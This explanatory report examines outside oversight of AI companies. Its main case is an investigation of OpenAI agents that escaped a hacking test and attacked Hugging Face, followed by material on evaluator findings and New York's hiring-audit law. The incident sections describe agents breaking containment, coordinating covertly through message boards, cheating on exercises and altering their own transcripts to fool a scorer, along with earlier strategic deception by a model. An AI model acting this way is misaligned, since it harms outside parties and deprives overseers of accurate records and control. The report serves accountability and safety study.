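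METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The same analysis gave a figure of only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

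Access to the private documents let METR correct the impression Anthropic had given the public. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

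Readers could check much less of the evidence than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could add to the danger METR was studying. METR at least published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing. In the pilot, some redactions had gone unmentioned.

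When a company has some control over the text, an unwelcome finding is usually stronger evidence, but it is unclear how unwelcome this one was. Anthropic's chief executive had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and fast progress may also impress customers. METR's doubt about the early-warning threshold is better evidence of METR's independence, because it called into question the company's account of its own safety.

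Bot Mutiny also reports two problems that METR disclosed about the assessment. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division and could not require Anthropic to go ahead with the check.

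## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About two months earlier, METR had warned that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly start to run without permission. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in a closed environment with some safeguards turned off, and agents running on two of the models got out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and announced this the next day.

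AI executives pressed OpenAI for more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised to publish a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. It also let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

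### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for the analysis, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported. The parties agreed on the scope on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they could answer:

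1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The others resemble questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, but METR had wanted to ask more. The agreed scope left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. A wider pattern was a real possibility, since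 METR's four-company report had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, the day it believed the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. This excluded similar behaviour during training in May and attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. Almost all the data the investigators saw came from 7 July or later.

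The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days instead of the planned two. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

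OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. Readers have to trust that judgement, but they can see what the terms excluded. By contrast, a company could have left METR's four-company exercise without outsiders knowing.

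### How the findings changed over three visits

After the investigators reported gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice. Their account of each visit is unusually direct evidence of how valuable access is.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first and about 200 more later; the full record of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day | They could draw no confident conclusions |
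| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all, with time to study the messages | They understood the agents' reasoning better, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | They could reconstruct the agents' joint projects, and found that some agents had altered their own transcripts |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these left out, the investigators took a random sample of messages between agents and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They succeeded for only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the investigators traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the larger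 set of transcripts.

The extra records also corrected a basic mistake by making it possible to match messages to authors. The investigators had thought that a name appearing throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, but it usually referred to a single agent, one of the incident's main organisers, which had assigned work to many of the others.

The investigators made progress partly because they had more transcripts, but they also needed time to notice an odd case and design a new search. At least 96 transcripts in the final set, or about 7%, contained altered records. If these were equally common in the first 285 transcripts, the investigators already had about 20 of them and had overlooked them.

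In their final report, Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

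If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the public would have received a report by respected outsiders with few firm findings. OpenAI deserves credit for extending it. But the investigators had asked for much broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI preferred to continue with the data they already had, saying the rest would take substantial time to assemble. It provided the larger set only after the tracing exercise showed how much was missing.

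### Altered records and an AI analyst that had taken part

Some of OpenAI's agents went further than Volkswagen's software and changed the record of what they had done. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they developed ways to make a transcript show a command or result that differed from the real one. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out.

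The alterations the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. They could not rule out others, because a successful forgery would be designed to be hard to detect. But they think an undetectable forgery would be so much more sophisticated than these experiments that they would have seen some attempts in between. They also doubt that anyone tampered with the record of messages in a way that mattered, though OpenAI copied the record on 20 July, after agents had gained extensive access to its infrastructure.

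Another problem was the length of the transcripts, which Semafor compared to about 10,000 typical novels, or more than 500 per investigator for each day on site. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had hidden a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code behind a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review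 the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have caught it if it had lied. They checked as much as they could by hand, but for some of their searches they had no time to read much of the resulting analysis. They also say they could not have completed the work in the time available without AI.

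The conclusions differ in how much they depend on the AI analysts. A quotation or an altered record is good evidence once a person has checked it. Claims that a behaviour, such as trying to deceive humans, was rare or absent are weaker because they depend on the AI analysts having recognised every case. If the analysts were biased in favour of other agents, the incident would also look less serious than it was.

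Commentators asked why the investigators had not used another company's model. Using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, although a model with public weights could have run on OpenAI's own computers. Even a partial second analysis would have been a check like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

### How OpenAI's report compares

OpenAI's report covers a longer period than the outside investigation and includes many of the subjects that OpenAI had closed to the investigators. The investigators did not see the report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

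| Subject | Outside investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Almost entirely 7–13 July | May to July |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to the exercises |
| Altered records | In at least 96 transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs its graders or monitors see |
| Missed warnings | Outside the scope | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue |
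| Causes in training | Outside the scope | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing of the environment |
| Safeguards used for customers | Outside the scope | They would have flagged most of the dangerous actions tested |

The disagreement about motive matters for prevention. Guarding the answers better could reduce the danger if agents only wanted solutions, but it would do little to stop agents that already had answers and wanted to fool the scorer. The investigators have the more detailed evidence on motive, from an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' work. However, the two motives overlapped, and the investigators had not checked the classifications carefully.

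The statements about altered records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI may have meant different logs from the transcripts it gave the investigators, but it does not explain the difference. Without the outside report, readers would have had no reason to doubt the company's assurance. According to both reports, the agents made little effort to deceive humans.

Only OpenAI has described how it missed the early signs. After the alert on 27 June, responders discovered that agents in an ExploitGym test were using an internal service to exchange messages, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity broke the service on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the intrusion. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The alert fell within the dates the investigators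 could study, but none of their seven questions allowed them to assess the decision to continue.

OpenAI's most reassuring claim comes from preliminary experiments, in which it reports that models can be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they run with its customer software and instructions. This may be true, but the outside investigators could not test this claim either.

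### Criticism of the inquiry and the replies

Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. The outside investigators describe them only in general terms. According to their report, OpenAI told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned the agent that it would fail if it used any other approach. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) criticized OpenAI's account for its lack of reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture, and found the outside report far more revealing.

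Other commentators objected to the inquiry itself. They argued that three people were too few, that the scope avoided the most important questions, and that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and refuse to invite its authors back. Some thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned they would not see how the agents had first begun to cooperate. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice given the investigators more data.

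Richard Blumenthal, a US senator, made similar criticisms in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The investigators themselves give a similar account. Blumenthal also asked whether the company had denied them any information they requested, and what its Safety and Security Committee had done.

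Blumenthal was less accurate about the findings. The investigators say agents risked failing their own exercises in experiments that might give other agents information about the scorer, but Blumenthal wrote that agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider operation.

The senator also wrote that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers had warned that technical changes in Astra could make a similar investigation harder in the future. The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning and would have learned much less about the agents' motives from actions alone.

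Wijk and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They acknowledge that they were trying not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. They also changed the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. But they stand by their claims, call the exercise an excellent precedent, and praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly while the company's own investigation was still under way.

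OpenAI said it made many of its redactions to protect intellectual property. It also presented the outside work as one part of a larger response, in which the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Contrary to one complaint, then, a company outside OpenAI did examine the breach, but outside counsel had hired CrowdStrike to assist with OpenAI's response, so CrowdStrike was not an independent investigator reporting to the public.

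The investigation is a valuable precedent mainly because the investigators found things that OpenAI's report omitted or appeared to contradict. It is a poor model for deciding what outsiders may ask because, unlike the National Transportation Safety Board, these investigators needed the company's consent for each new set of data and could not assess its decisions.

### Personal and staff ties to AI companies

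The dispute soon extended to the investigators' connections. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This timing rules out a conflict involving a sitting board member during the investigation, but it does not establish when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the appointment.

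Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Such a tie could make an evaluator more lenient towards a former employer or harsher towards its rivals. Critics pointed to links between some evaluators and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long promoted concern about the dangers of AI. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading AI companies.

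METR refuses money from frontier AI companies, but personal ties remain. Companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at AI companies are well suited to judge their models. The FAA's difficulty in judging Boeing's incomplete documents supports part of this defence. But an expert with ties to a company does not have to be the one who investigates it. An evaluator can disclose a tie and give the work to a colleague, or have somebody without the tie review it, as METR did at Anthropic.

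There is no evidence that the marriage influenced the report. The report contains findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including altered transcripts that the company's account did not mention.

Other candidates for the job also have conflicts of interest. Curi reported that Elon Musk had suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models. The companies would have the expertise, but each would benefit from a rival's failure and from seeing its secrets. Commercial firms such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients, and would have a financial interest in keeping those clients.

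### Later disclosures

Soon after the two reports appeared, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. According to Blumenthal, the agents had used the site to communicate for weeks, and the researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and acted to cut off access. If so, the company knew about another such channel when it agreed on the scope of the investigation in July. Wijk and colleagues had reported hearing from several OpenAI researchers that the models had used improvised message boards since at least May, but they could not investigate whether these were part of a broader pattern.

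In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and proposed a voluntary system for reporting such events, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' disclosures were welcome but that relying on their goodwill was not enough.

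## Whether AI companies act on what outside evaluators find

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident could report what OpenAI's agents had done, but they could not make the company change anything. Most outside testers of AI models are in the same position. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that companies act on outside findings anyway. They identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

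### How the researchers selected the findings

Casper and colleagues started with evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed the findings in several steps.

| Step | Number | Compared with the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | About 2.5 per report |
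| Adverse findings that the researchers could track | 211 | 19% |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% |
| Findings without a qualifying company response | 154 | 86% |

The third step removed the most findings. To be trackable, a finding had to rest on test evidence and concern an identifiable model or developer, because nobody can check whether a company responded to a finding about an unnamed model. Britain's AISI, for example, tested four leading models and published its findings without naming the models, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

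A trackable finding also had to describe a credible hazard by the standards of AI companies' own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they intend to guard against. This is fair to the companies because it judges them on risks they named themselves. But the frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, so we can probably learn little from the 211 findings about matters such as bias or privacy.

The sample contains only published reports, which could distort the result in either direction. If a tester privately warns a company about a flaw and the company fixes it before release, the finding may never appear in a report. But a company that controls publication can also withhold an embarrassing finding and do nothing about it. A company can also avoid a finding by refusing the test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September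 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI.

### What counts as a response

Casper and colleagues counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributed it to the outside finding. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk.

Many real reactions don't meet this standard, which requires a company to name a change it made because of the finding. A company might fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the tester. It might replace the model with one that doesn't have the flaw, or show that the tester was wrong. Publishing the finding isn't enough either. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model had attacked targets outside AISI's hacking exercise, but to qualify, the company would also have to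 name a change it made because of that result.

Researchers in other fields have used more detailed categories for responses. *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* describes how Stanley Cohen divided governments' reactions to human rights reports into official denial, attacks on the critic and partial acknowledgement. An AI company could react in any of these ways and still count as having no documented response under the Belfer definition.

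The strict definition is useful because a company can't satisfy it with a general statement about taking safety seriously. The attribution requirement also helps separate changes prompted by a finding from changes the company would have made anyway. Proportionality is harder to judge. If a company blocks one wording of a dangerous request and other wordings still work, reasonable people could disagree about whether it has responded. But a few disputed cases would not change the overall conclusion. If ten more of the 154 findings counted as answered, the share without a response would fall from 86% to 80%.

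### Three cases in which companies made changes

AI companies respond most clearly to outside evaluators when they fix a security flaw. In 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that an attacker could combine with a trick on the model itself to take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI described the flaws that September, credited CAISI and said it had fixed them within one business day.

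A security flaw is easier to deal with than bad behavior by a model. Engineers can rerun the attack to see whether it still works, and software companies have long experience of crediting outsiders who report flaws. Companies may take longer to act when a tester finds that a model deceives people.

Apollo Research found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often engaged in strategic deception, and it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic trained the model further, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version in May 2025. It published Apollo's advice in the model's system card. The warning may have affected the release, but Anthropic might have done the further training without it.

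In the third case, AISI got GPT-5.5 to give prohibited hacking advice. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity attack. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI may well have fixed the flaw, but AISI could not confirm this.

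Testing an AI model both before and after the company adds safeguards would provide better evidence of whether it is safe. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends that companies publish both sets of results, since the later results alone can hide a dangerous ability. The paper found that outsiders mostly test the version with safeguards, perhaps because companies give them little access to the earlier one.

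### How much inaction the 86% could represent

The companies appear not to have responded to 154 of the 179 findings. They ignored at most that many, provided that the researchers classified the other 25 correctly. The true number depends on how many repairs went unannounced or uncredited. If the companies quietly dealt with half of the 154, they ignored 77 findings, or 43% of the total. They ignored fewer than 10% of the total only if they quietly dealt with at least 137 of the 154, or 89%.

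Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of outside evaluators' findings they act on. Companies often say nothing about their safety work, and their silence is difficult to interpret. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. This is good evidence that outsiders can't check the companies' safety work, but much weaker evidence that none was done, since the companies could have tested those models privately.

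Timing could also inflate the Belfer figure. The study appeared on 18 November, so a company had less than three months to respond to a report from the end of August 2026. Academic papers often concern models that a company has already replaced and may see little point in fixing. If a model's weights are public, a fix won't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

Companies failed to act on at most 86% of the findings, but the share of flaws that remain could be higher. If a company announces a proportionate safeguard that later turns out not to work, the finding still counts as having a response.

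Casper and colleagues find limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This is narrower than claiming that companies ignore most dangers, but it still matters to anyone who relies on outside testing, because a customer who reads about a serious flaw usually can't tell from the company's public statements whether the flaw is still there.

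### What policymakers did with the findings

The researchers also found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 trackable findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action.

These figures don't measure the value of outside testing to governments very well. An official can cite a finding without changing any rule, and a body of research can persuade a legislature even if no single result is credited. Governments also had few legal powers over frontier models for most of the period. Still, on the public record, governments almost never forced a company to act on a particular finding, which makes it harder to argue that companies' silence is harmless because governments step in.

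### Whether test results affect releases

According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, tests before release increasingly shape companies' release decisions. But of the 519 evaluations the paper traced from citations in 75 system cards, 68% were the companies' own. This count doesn't measure how much each test influenced those decisions, and one alarming result from outside could matter more than many routine internal ones.

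A company can also explain away a bad result more easily if it never said what would count as one. In a drug trial, the company names the primary outcome before it has any results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay from 2025, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biology and hacking, where the models often score well. Cotra makes a related point about loss of control, which there is no settled way to measure. It is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment test is safe or has learned in training to do well on such tests.

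Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. In those incidents, models had misbehaved, in some cases inside other organisations' systems. The slowdowns are therefore better evidence that companies respond to incidents than that they respond to warnings from testers.

Some critics conclude that outside evaluation does more harm than good. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that it moves the burden of proof away from AI companies, because an outsider has to show that a model is dangerous and the company can release it if the outsider fails. The Belfer figures strengthen this objection, because even an outsider who succeeds may get no visible response. But the objection is a stronger argument for requiring companies to act on test results than for abolishing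 the tests. Abolition would not by itself oblige companies to prove that their models are safe, and without the tests, outside evaluators would not have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

### Follow-up duties in other industries

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies' responses more consistent. Some American rules impose such duties.

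| Industry | What a company must do after a bad finding | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Answer a warning letter from the FDA, normally within 15 working days | The FDA closes the case only after it has verified the corrections, usually by inspecting again |
| Drugs | Propose a new safety label within 30 days of an FDA notice, or explain why the label needs no change | The FDA can order the change |
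| Nuclear energy | Tell the regulator in writing what it has corrected and when it will fully comply | Inspectors can check the correction at the plant |
| Cars | Repair a safety defect free of charge | The maker reports every quarter on how many cars it has repaired |
| Auditing of public companies | Correct faults in the audit firm's quality controls within 12 months | The oversight board publishes its criticism if the firm fails to satisfy it |

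The rule for auditors is especially relevant to private fixes. An audit firm can keep criticism confidential if it corrects its faults in time, which gives it a reason to act, and the oversight board checks the correction. Someone outside the firm therefore knows what happened, which isn't the case when AI companies keep their fixes confidential.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI. The company would send a record of its corrections, with its reasons for them, to the outside verifier and to the body that supervises the verifier. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the corrections had introduced new faults or brought back old ones. This would have addressed the doubt about GPT-5.5, because AISI, or another tester in its position,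 would have had the final version to test.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework 90% for its commitment to share test results with the relevant people, but 50% for third-party replication of safeguard tests. Anthropic had promised to publish key materials and ask outside experts for their views, but had not required anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

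Copying the rules of older industries exactly would be unwise. An FDA inspector works under a law that defines a violation, but anyone can publish an evaluation of an AI model, and some evaluations will be wrong. If companies had to fix every reported flaw, engineers would have to spend time on the findings of poor research. A duty to respond is easier to defend, since a company could disagree and explain why. Someone would still have to decide which findings are serious enough to require a retest.

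A weaker form of follow-up needs no new law. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, publicly tracks responses to its nonbinding recommendations. Since 2005, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit organisation, has asked companies to answer criticism of their conduct and published their replies. An organisation that did this for AI would make it easy for companies to claim credit for fixes they hadn't announced. If a company did not answer a direct question about a serious flaw, its silence would be more informative than silence in the Belfer data, where the company may never have been asked.

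## Laws that require outside audits of AI

A company can more easily ignore an outside evaluator when no law requires the evaluation. New York City became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms when it began enforcing a law on hiring software in July 2023. The EU now expects developers of the most capable AI models to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions. California requires large developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators, and New York State will impose a similar requirement from January 2027.

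### What New York City requires of employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Such a tool might score CVs or choose which applicants get an interview.

The employer is responsible for the audit, although most employers lease the software from a vendor. The vendor may arrange the audit, and several employers may share an audit if each gives the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

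The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed requirements. No one can audit a tool if they were involved in building, distributing or using it, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose the auditor and pay the fee, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there.

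The auditor's main job is to calculate an "impact ratio" for each group of applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

1. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is 50% for men and 40% for women.

2. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one. The impact ratio is 50 ÷ 50 = 1 for men and 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 for women.

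If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. An employer can publish a ratio below 0.8 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

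The employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

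### What an impact ratio can miss

One person's result can change a small group's ratio considerably. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The city therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still report the group's numbers. This prevents false alarms, but it often leaves the smallest groups without a published ratio.

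Applicants who do not state their sex or race are a bigger problem, because the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose that, in the example of 100 men and 100 women, another 50 people applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all. The published ratio for women would still be 0.8. But if all 50 were women, the tool would have selected 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the true ratio would be 0.53. The employer has to publish the number of such applicants but not how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits and found that, after allowing for missing data, the tools' ratios could often fall below four-fifths.

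An auditor can calculate all these ratios from a list of applicants and outcomes without examining the software. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city lets auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required calculations also leave out age and disability and do not show whether the tool picks people who do the job well. A good result therefore supports a much narrower claim than "this software is fair".

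### Why nobody can count the employers that break the law

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software to rank applicants, and only one might need an audit, because the other gives an interview equal weight. An outsider can't see how much weight a manager gives to a score, and the employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers'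 questions, 23 said it did not apply to them.

An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be breaking the law. It might also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Because of it, researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Gerchick and colleagues had the same problem when they found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

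Employers also have a reason not to publish bad audits. A low published ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 over a year, but a discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk the fine.

The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Although these are auditors' impressions rather than a count, they suggest that published audits make hiring software look better than it is, just as medical journals made antidepressants look better than they were by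 leaving out failed trials.

### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's consumer department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not followed its formal procedure for these checks or consulted the city's technology office.

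Some of the 17 may not be violations. But the comparison probably understates the total, because researchers had already found published audits from all 32 companies. The sample therefore could not include employers that published nothing, which are the hardest cases under this law.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The state's auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator advised one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even if calls were routed correctly, applicants would rarely know enough to complain, because they can't tell whether an employer used a tool if it posted no notice.

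Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to commit to investigating everything the state had found. These refusals matter more than the number of recommendations accepted, because the department still depends on complaints to find violations.

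The city may now be more active. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which might reveal how an employer actually used a score. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

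Other states have been slow to copy the audit requirement. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that Connecticut's new law requires employers to tell applicants about a hiring tool but not to have it audited. The law's rules on these tools take effect in October 2027. Courts there may consider an employer's own tests for bias in discrimination cases. Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on employees, but in June 2026 it postponed its detailed rules on notices.

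### When the EU Code calls for outside evaluators

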